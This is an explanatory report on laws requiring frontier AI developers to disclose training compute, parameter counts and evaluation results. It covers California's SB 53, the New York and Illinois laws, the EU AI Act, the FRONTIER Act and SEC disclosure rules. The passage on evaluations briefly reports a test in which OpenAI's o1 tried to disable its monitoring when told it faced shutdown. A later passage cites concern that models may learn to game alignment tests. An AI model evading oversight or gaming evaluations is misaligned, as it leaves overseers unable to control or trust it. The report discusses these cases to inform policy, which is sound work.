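# Enforceable Disclosure Rules for Frontier AI: Training Compute, Parameter Counts and Evaluation Results

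## What are disclosure rules for frontier AI, and why make them compulsory?

Disclosure rules for frontier AI are laws that require developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to report certain facts about those models to the public or a government body. They are milder than licensing because developers don't need permission to release a model. Most proposals cover some mix of the amount of computation used in training, the model's size and its test results. Developers have long published some of this information voluntarily and withheld the rest. California made part of it compulsory in 2025, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement California's law. The European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties.

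### What the figures tell an outsider

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the developer adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. In later stages, human raters or automatic checkers score the model's whole answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour those that scored well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). California's law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

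Before release, the developer also runs evaluations. Some measure what the model can do, such as writing software or answering biology questions. Others test what it tends to do when left to itself, or whether a determined user can get around its safeguards. The developer usually publishes a selection of the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

Bachler and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that training compute figures help separate two causes of progress. A new model may beat the last one because the developer used more computing to train it, or because engineers found better methods. More computing requires chips from a handful of factories, new power supplies and the consent of local communities, so progress that depends on it could run into physical limits. Progress from better methods doesn't face these limits, and governments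 might get little warning of it. To tell the two causes apart, outsiders need compute figures for many models, along with their test results.

A parameter count measures the size of the finished model. It roughly indicates what hardware the model needs and how much each answer costs to produce. It is a poor guide to ability, because a small model trained for a long time on good data can outperform a larger one, and many models use only a fraction of their parameters (the "active" ones) for each token.

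Evaluation results come closest to what most people want to know, but they are also the easiest to misread. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, cites a test from the system card of OpenAI's o1, now an old model. When testers led o1 to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. That figure means little without the instructions the testers gave, the tools the model had and the number of attempts. Scores on tests of ability also depend on elicitation, or how well testers draw out what a model can do. A better prompt or more computing time can raise a score substantially, so a low score may show only that the testers did not try very hard.

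### Who needs which facts

Rules often require "transparency" without saying who the information is for. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, object that different readers make different decisions and that no single report will serve them all. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that drafts disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They think benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers.

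Among users, firms that build products on someone else's model want the most information. They take on some of the model's risks, so they want to know what kinds of data it was trained on, how it performed in risk tests and which safeguards they must add themselves. Chatbot users have more use for a plain account of what the product does with their data and where it is unreliable. A training compute figure is of little use to either group.

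Investors want to know a company's costs and liabilities, and who on the board is responsible for risk. Compute matters to them as an expense, and the final pre-training run may be a small part of that expense. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for later training and experiments.

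According to Bommasani and colleagues, governments can use the disclosed facts to check the AI they buy, design policy and decide where to direct limited enforcement resources. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a model crosses a legal threshold, what dangerous abilities the tests found and whether the developer kept to its own safety rules. Some of that detail would be unwise to publish. Researchers need details that other readers skip: the code and prompts behind a test, and how many of the test questions had already appeared in the training data.

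### The parts of a rule

A legislature that wants compute figures must first specify whom the rule binds, using a threshold in FLOP, revenue or number of users. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to provide for changing the metric itself as well as the number. The legislature must then specify whether developers report compute for the final training run alone or include all the failed experiments, because a developer with a choice will report whichever figure suits it.

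The rule must also name a recipient. Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, so Bommasani and colleagues favour publication in many cases, with sensitive facts going to a government agency or an accredited auditor. Disclosures must be filed before a release, rather than annually, if they are to inform a decision about it. An inspector, an outside evaluator or an employee with legal protection for speaking up must be able to check the figure, and there must be a penalty if it is false or missing. A rule with neither a check nor a penalty adds little to the promises that developers already make.

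### Why firms might disclose without a law

There is a respectable argument that compulsory disclosure rules are unnecessary. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a firm with private knowledge of its product's quality may have to reveal it, because customers will take silence as bad news. Economists call this unraveling. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains, the firm with the best news speaks up, which makes silence look worse, so the firm with the next best news speaks up too, and so on.

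Suppose three developers sell models worth $90, $60 and $30 to a customer. Customers know these three values but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes test results, customers will pay the average, $60, for any of the models. The best developer loses $30 by staying silent, so it publishes. Customers then infer that a silent developer is either the middle one or the worst, and they offer $45, the average of $60 and $30. The middle developer can get $60 by publishing, so it does too. The worst developer then gets $30 whether or not it publishes. Customers now know what each model is worth, without a law requiring disclosure.

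### What developers publish by choice

AI developers do not always disclose technical details voluntarily. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave test results for the company's new model but withheld its size, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the value of transparency.

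The fullest survey of current practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced annually by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Seven companies reported on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents with an AI agent's help. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and companies could then contest the results. Their challenges raised the average score by almost ten points, so the scores partly depend on how much effort a company put into answering.

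The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66; Google scored 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Two other changes are better evidence that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. And according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30% of the companies the project approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

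The lowest-scoring categories were the properties of training data (15%), data on usage (25%) and compute (26%). Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for their final training run, and the developers whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about the model, a category that includes its size.

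Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do. But only two released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat those tests, and none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report capabilities more readily than risks because a good capability score helps sell the model, while a report of its risks may help someone sue.

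The Index covers flagship models as of May 2025, which are now several generations old. Disclosure of compute appears worse in more recent evidence. The research group Epoch AI tracks thousands of models, and Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* uses its records to separate figures developers reported from those Epoch AI estimated. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no company-reported figure for any model on a timeline of the leading ones, and almost all the leading models of the past year lacked even a rough estimate. Bachler and colleagues warn that the estimates that do exist can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

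Some voluntary disclosure is new and substantial. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. But Anthropic chose those measures, and no other developer has to report them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which covers 13 organisations, describes uneven progress in public reporting, with developers sharing more information privately.

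### Where the unraveling argument fails

The 1981 result holds only if disclosure is "truthful and costless", as Suijs puts it in a later paper, and the audience knows the firm has something to disclose. All of these conditions are hard to meet in AI.

The simplest reason for a developer to stay silent is that publishing can be costly. Suppose it costs each of the three developers $20, because rivals learn from what they publish. The best still publishes and nets $70. The middling one would net $40, less than the $45 it can get by saying nothing, so it stays silent and customers can no longer tell it from the worst. If publishing costs $50, even the best stays silent. AI developers do face such costs, since a compute figure may reveal strategy and a list of training data may invite a copyright suit.

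Truthfulness is harder to ensure. If the worst developer can claim to be worth $90 and nobody can refute it, all three will make the claim, customers will ignore it and the price will go back to $60. A developer could understate its compute by half, and its figure would still be well within the margin of error of the best outside estimates. Risk is harder still, because there may be no definite claim to refute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the alignment tests.

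Customers can also infer a bad result from silence only if they know that the developer has tested its model. Suppose there are six developers, two at each of three levels of quality, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The best and the middling developers with results publish them. The silent group then consists of three developers with nothing to report and one that is hiding a bad result, and customers cannot tell them apart. The four models are worth $52.50 on average, so the developer with the bad result gets $52.50 for a model worth $30. Something similar happened with ExxonMobil. Bommasani and colleagues recount that its researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The public could hardly hold the company's silence against it without knowing that the research existed.

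This last failure matters more for evaluations than for compute. Outsiders can't tell which tests a developer ran and dropped, but they know it has a compute figure because, as Ritchie points out, companies need one for regulatory reporting. Cost may explain why developers withhold it. Another explanation, mentioned in the full title of *Silence is Safest*, is uncertainty about what the audience prefers. A very large figure might please investors but alarm a regulator or the neighbours of a data centre, in which case there is no "best" news for the unraveling to start from.

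A compulsory rule can repair some of this. A fixed list of required facts tells the audience what exists, so a gap in a filing becomes visible. A duty on every large developer at once means that no firm suffers for being the only one to speak, though a firm with a real trade secret still loses it if the filing is public. Ziosi and colleagues add an argument about timing: AI changes so fast that early regulation may fix the wrong practices in place and late regulation may leave people exposed, so it makes sense to begin by requiring evidence. Compulsion alone does not make the evidence true, which is why the California Report, drawing on the history of tobacco, asks for independent verification as well. (Its support for the Index's findings is less independent than it looks, since Bommasani leads the Index and was a lead writer of both documents.)

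Cotra's objection, which is more awkward for lawmakers, is that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing when nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. That seems right about risk evaluations, where a rule would first have to define what counts as a test. The objection is much weaker against a duty to publish training compute, which developers already know.

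## What must developers disclose under today's laws?

None of the three American states with frontier AI laws appears to require developers to publish their training compute. California uses compute to decide which developers its law covers, but lets them keep the figure private. The European Union requires developers to record both compute and parameter counts, but mainly for regulators. The main bill in Congress takes California's approach and could also stop states from going further.

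### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to pass that number. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue has only the lighter duties.

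The threshold excludes some companies that have been relatively open. For example, AI21 Labs published a compute figure in 2024 for a model that would have needed about 170 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. The list does not include training compute or parameter count. The law mentions parameters, under the name "model weights", only in connection with their theft or misuse.

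A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its own framework. It can put these summaries in a system card. The law does not define "summary." If a developer runs 40 tests of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the law seems to allow it to publish either all 40 scores with the prompts or one paragraph reporting that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold. A separate ban on misleading statements limits how selective that paragraph can be. The developer does not have to report how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use or how hard the testers tried.

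The summaries need only cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. If tests showed that a model gave dangerous medical advice, the developer would not have to report the results, because patients would be harmed in separate incidents.

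Much of the rest depends on rules that the developer writes for itself. Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to deploy a model and secures unreleased weights. The legislature left the thresholds and tests to developers, but it required them to comply with whatever they publish. Developers must review their frameworks every year. They can weaken them, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any material change.

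This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a precise commitment is easier to break. *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed these frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models that a developer "deploys", meaning makes available to third parties. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months without publishing a report. It must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The clause does not say how many assessments a developer must carry out, but the developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages these risks.

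Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and alert the relevant authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt.

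SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it need not involve them at all. Outsiders also cannot easily check which companies the law covers. A later section, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, aiming for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Outsiders cannot verify the current definition because only the developer knows how much compute it used, and outside estimates are rough. A company whose model used slightly more than the threshold of 10^26 operations could treat it as falling slightly below, publish nothing, and probably escape notice. Publishing compute figures would help only if developers just under the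 threshold had to publish them too.

The law is deliberately mild. The legislature's findings describe published frameworks as an existing industry practice that some developers follow inconsistently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills with foreign rules, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* urges states to keep aligning on the elements that the three laws share, including published frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. OpenAI's support is some evidence that the laws place little burden on the largest developers. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish the compute figure that it withheld for GPT-4.

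### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), these developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and must register by the day the law takes effect through a portal that the state opened on 10 November.

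The clearest difference between New York's and California's rules is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. Developers must report within 72 hours of discovering the incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

New York is also building some capacity to check what it receives. A new state office, DIGIT, will oversee the large developers, and a research centre at SUNY Binghamton will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding, but its findings will depend on how much access developers give it. A state spokesperson declined to give Chip Dispatch's source details of how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

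Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes duties similar to California's but goes further on verification by requiring independent audits of safety compliance. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, calls the audits the bill's main distinguishing feature. A compliance audit can catch a developer that skipped a test its framework required, but it can do little about a framework that required too few tests.

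The three laws are otherwise similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists their shared requirements as frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and enforcement. Neither that list nor Chip Dispatch's account of what New York and Illinois add mentions compute or parameter counts.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only law now in force that covers compute, parameters and evaluation results by name. Annex XI of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's architecture and number of parameters. They must also record the computational resources used in training (the Act gives the number of floating-point operations as an example), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption.

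Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying the model's limitations. It must also describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These details go well beyond a summary and would cover much of what a reader needs to interpret a score.

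The basic documentation duty also applies to much smaller models. European Commission guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so a model of the size AI21 Labs disclosed would probably fall under Annex XI. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

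The public sees very little of this. The developer keeps the file and gives it to the AI Office (the Commission unit that supervises these models) or a national authority on request. Officials must protect the trade secrets in it. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter set of facts under Annex XII, which includes the number of parameters but not the training compute. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but they don't have to publish the model's training compute or size.

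The one way the public might learn something about training compute is through the list of models with systemic risk that the Act instructs the Commission to publish. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, so a model's presence on the list would suggest that it had passed the threshold, though not by how much.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and imposing fines. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring. The proposal did not change Annex XI.

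An EU regulator can therefore obtain the figures that an American regulator cannot, but only by asking for them. If it doesn't ask, a false compute figure could remain in a company's files for years. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act partly fills this gap, because developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model around the time of its release.

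### What Congress might require

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities, their protections for model weights and the results of adversarial tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. These reports went to the government, not the public. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect them quarterly but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 sets up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft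 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The most developed proposal for a compulsory federal rule is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Its lead sponsors, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill borrows California's threshold of 10^26 operations and most of the state's required transparency report (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

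The FRONTIER Act, a bill, sorts developers by AI spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer would be one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. A very large developer would be one that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and has spent $3 billion on research in those three years would count as large under the bill, but would have only the lighter duties in California.

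The bill adds less to what developers must disclose. Developers would have to publish "information relating to" each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results, in a machine-readable format. That could mean more than the summaries California requires, but the bill's next paragraph refers to the same items as "summaries". Neither the transparency report nor the registration statement would include compute or parameter counts. The registration statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts.

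The FRONTIER Act has stricter requirements for outside checks and incident reporting. Large developers would have to commission an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. Very large ones would also need a licensed independent verifier to report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A developer that followed a lax framework could therefore pass the audit and still get a bad report from the verifier. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, including the theft of model weights even if no one was hurt. The Act would also go well beyond disclosure by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

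Under one clause, a Commerce Department official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. This could become a problem if better training methods allowed a developer to build an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, because only Congress could bring that model under the law.

| Law | Who is covered | Compute | Parameters | Evaluations | Public or confidential | Outside check |
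|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Threshold only | No | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and results | Public; internal-use summaries confidential | None required |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | No known duty to publish | No known duty to publish | Transparency reports similar to California's | Frameworks and transparency reports public | State office and research centre review frameworks |
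| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027) | Similar to California | No known duty to publish | No known duty to publish | Similar to California | Similar to California | Independent compliance audits |
| EU AI Act (since August 2025) | General-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Detailed methods and results for systemic-risk models | Regulators on request; business customers also get parameter counts | AI Office can demand documents and test models |
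| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Threshold only | No | Information on each catastrophic risk assessment and its results | Public, with redactions; internal-use summaries confidential | Annual audit for large developers; licensed verifier for very large ones |

### Would federal law replace the state laws?

The US Constitution lets Congress override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set terms for their own purchases.

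The bill does not define "new", so its meaning here is unclear. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from a newsletter that favours the bill, describes the federal rules as taking precedence over new state laws. On that reading, SB 53 might survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause is aimed at. The sponsors' intention seems plain, but a court would start with the text, and the ambiguity could keep the question in litigation for years.

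The override covers disclosure about a model's "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment" where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A state could not require developers to publish training compute as a warning sign of dangerous models, even though the federal law would not require it. A state might still be able to require the figure for another reason, such as planning for electricity demand.

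Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, register and commission an audit, but Section 9 contains no such delay. If it covers existing state laws, developers could be free of the state duties for months before the federal ones begin.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that nothing in the bill makes its override of state law depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency sections, states would still be unable to act and no disclosure rule would be left. The worry is reasonable, since American courts generally try to strike only the invalid part of a statute. The post argues that adding one sentence would fix the problem.

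The sponsors have already narrowed the override once. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked all state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Rep. Lori Trahan's office has since reported that the narrower July version won over another critic, the group Public Knowledge. But the July version also drops the three-year limit, so states would keep more of their powers over AI in general but permanently lose power over disclosure.

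Supporters of a single federal rule argue that AI development crosses state lines. The White House, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, calls it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Sponsors of the June draft also argued that federal officials could handle transparency and auditing better than states. California accepted a version of this argument in SB 53, which bars its cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

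The burden of having three state laws looks modest so far. A developer can mostly satisfy them by meeting New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere and commissioning the audits that Illinois requires. The argument for a single rule will get stronger if more states pass laws and the requirements begin to conflict.

A separate Senate proposal would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters account of talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. They had published no text, so outsiders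 could not tell whether developers would have to disclose any particular figure.

The House bill is also changing. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York law takes effect. Unless Congress passes the bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

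## How does securities law make companies disclose?

Since the 1930s, American law has required companies to publish unwelcome facts about themselves if they want to raise money from the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the system. Unlike California's AI law, securities law requires outside audits, makes executives personally vouch for each report, and lets investors sue over a false one.

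### From registration to lawsuit

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The statement describes the business and its main risks and includes audited accounts, and most of it goes into the prospectus that buyers receive. The company cannot complete a sale until the statement takes effect. SEC staff read drafts and send back questions, but they don't check the answers against the company's records. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

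Registration is effective because a company must disclose every required item before it can raise money. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement. It published the filing in late October and listed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

Once listed, a company must publish an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a Form 8-K when certain events occur, generally within four business days. SEC rules list the items each form must cover. Readers can therefore spot a missing item, compare companies, and compare this year's figures with last year's.

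Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no materially false statements. Knowingly making a false certification is a crime, so executives have good reason to ask subordinates where the numbers came from before they sign.

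The Act also covers internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Management must assess them every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives its own opinion on them. A newly listed company has until its second annual report to do this. For training compute, the equivalent might be a log of all training runs that engineers cannot edit without being detected. Controls like these make a false figure harder to produce and leave records for investigators.

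Finally, the SEC and investors can both sue. An investor who bought shares under a false prospectus does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and auditors may also be liable unless they show they took reasonable care, which gives them reason to check the prospectus. Investors who sue for fraud over later reports must generally show that the company lied or was reckless, and that this caused their loss.

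In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes some other statement misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that omits a required item. A legislature that wants training compute figures would therefore do better to list them as a required item than to rely on a general ban on misleading statements.

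### The cyber-incident rule

The closest precedent for reporting AI incidents is a rule on cyberattacks that the SEC adopted in 2023. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a listed company that suffers a material cybersecurity incident must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, not of discovering it. For example, a company that finds an intruder on Monday 2 March and concludes on Friday 13 March that the damage is material has until Thursday 19 March to file, 17 days after the discovery. The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay", a standard that is open to interpretation. The US Attorney General can postpone publication if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

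Before 2023, companies had only guidance on disclosing cyber-attacks. SEC staff first issued it in 2011, and the Commission itself expanded it in 2018. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed in that period with attacks that outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light. Amir, Levi and Livne concluded that managers tended to hide the more serious attacks. Part of the larger fall may have been punishment for the concealment itself, but the pattern fits one weakness of the unraveling argument, which is that investors can't punish silence about something they don't know exists.

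The 2023 rule produced quicker reports, but they often contained little detail. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 filings by 48 companies from roughly the rule's first year and found that fewer than one in ten described the incident's material impact. Many early filers used Item 1.05 before they had decided whether the incident was material. In May 2024, the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked companies to report such cases under a different item, so that investors could tell which incidents were material. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) are more favourable in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, judging that the rule, together with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked", making reports more timely and easier to compare. Reports can be timely and still lack detail, because a company four days into an investigation may not know much.

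### Does compulsory disclosure help investors?

The effects of disclosure rules are hard to measure because the rules usually reach every company at once, leaving no unaffected companies for comparison. The United States came close to a natural experiment in 1964, when Congress extended the rules for companies on the main stock exchanges to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the newly covered companies with similar exchange-listed ones that the law did not affect.

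Shares of the most affected companies returned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around their announcements that they had begun to comply. Between the bill's proposal and its taking effect, they outperformed the comparison group by 11.5% to 22.1%. The 3.5% estimate is safer, because other events could have caused the two groups to diverge over the much longer period. Investors evidently valued the rules, but the researchers could not tell how much of the gain was new wealth and how much was transferred from insiders who could no longer exploit their private knowledge.

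The evidence on later rules is less favourable, especially for small companies. In 2004, companies with more than $75 million of shares in public hands had to start complying with Sarbanes-Oxley's internal control rules, while those just below that threshold could wait. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of the threshold. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees and made reported earnings more conservative, but on balance it reduced the companies' market value.

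Some companies leave a market rather than comply with its disclosure rules. In 1999, a US market for small companies' shares began requiring those companies to file with the SEC. About three-quarters of those that had not been filing moved to a market with no such requirement (Bushee and Leuz, 2005, *Economic consequences of SEC disclosure regulation*). The shares of those that stayed became easier to trade.

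The cost of compliance should matter less for frontier AI, at least where a law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The benefit is harder to predict from these studies, because all three measured outcomes for investors, and a rise in the share price does not show that anyone outside the company became safer.

### A proposal to use the SEC for AI

In a proposal from the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit research organisation, Strauss and colleagues propose governing AI through this existing system. They want the SEC to start with guidance on which AI facts companies should already be reporting. The SEC would then add an item for AI incidents, modelled on the cyber rule, to Form 8-K and a standing section on AI to the annual report. This section would cover how the company tests and monitors its AI systems, who is accountable for them and which outside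 suppliers it depends on. It would use machine-readable labels so that analysts could compare companies.

Whether a company had to report an incident would depend on the incident's effect on the business. Strauss and colleagues give the examples of a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. They prefer this test to "arbitrary technical thresholds" because courts and investors already understand it. Companies would not have to report every software update. But a developer whose new model was found to be good at designing pathogens would not have to report this either, unless the discovery affected its operations, customers or finances.

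To show that current reporting is inadequate, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small OpenAI model to classify the tone of those with enough text, and it labelled 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Most of the filings concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals and computing contracts, and few mentioned safety. Many companies used Item 8.01, a catch-all for voluntary disclosures. The researchers take this as a sign that companies don't know where to report AI news.

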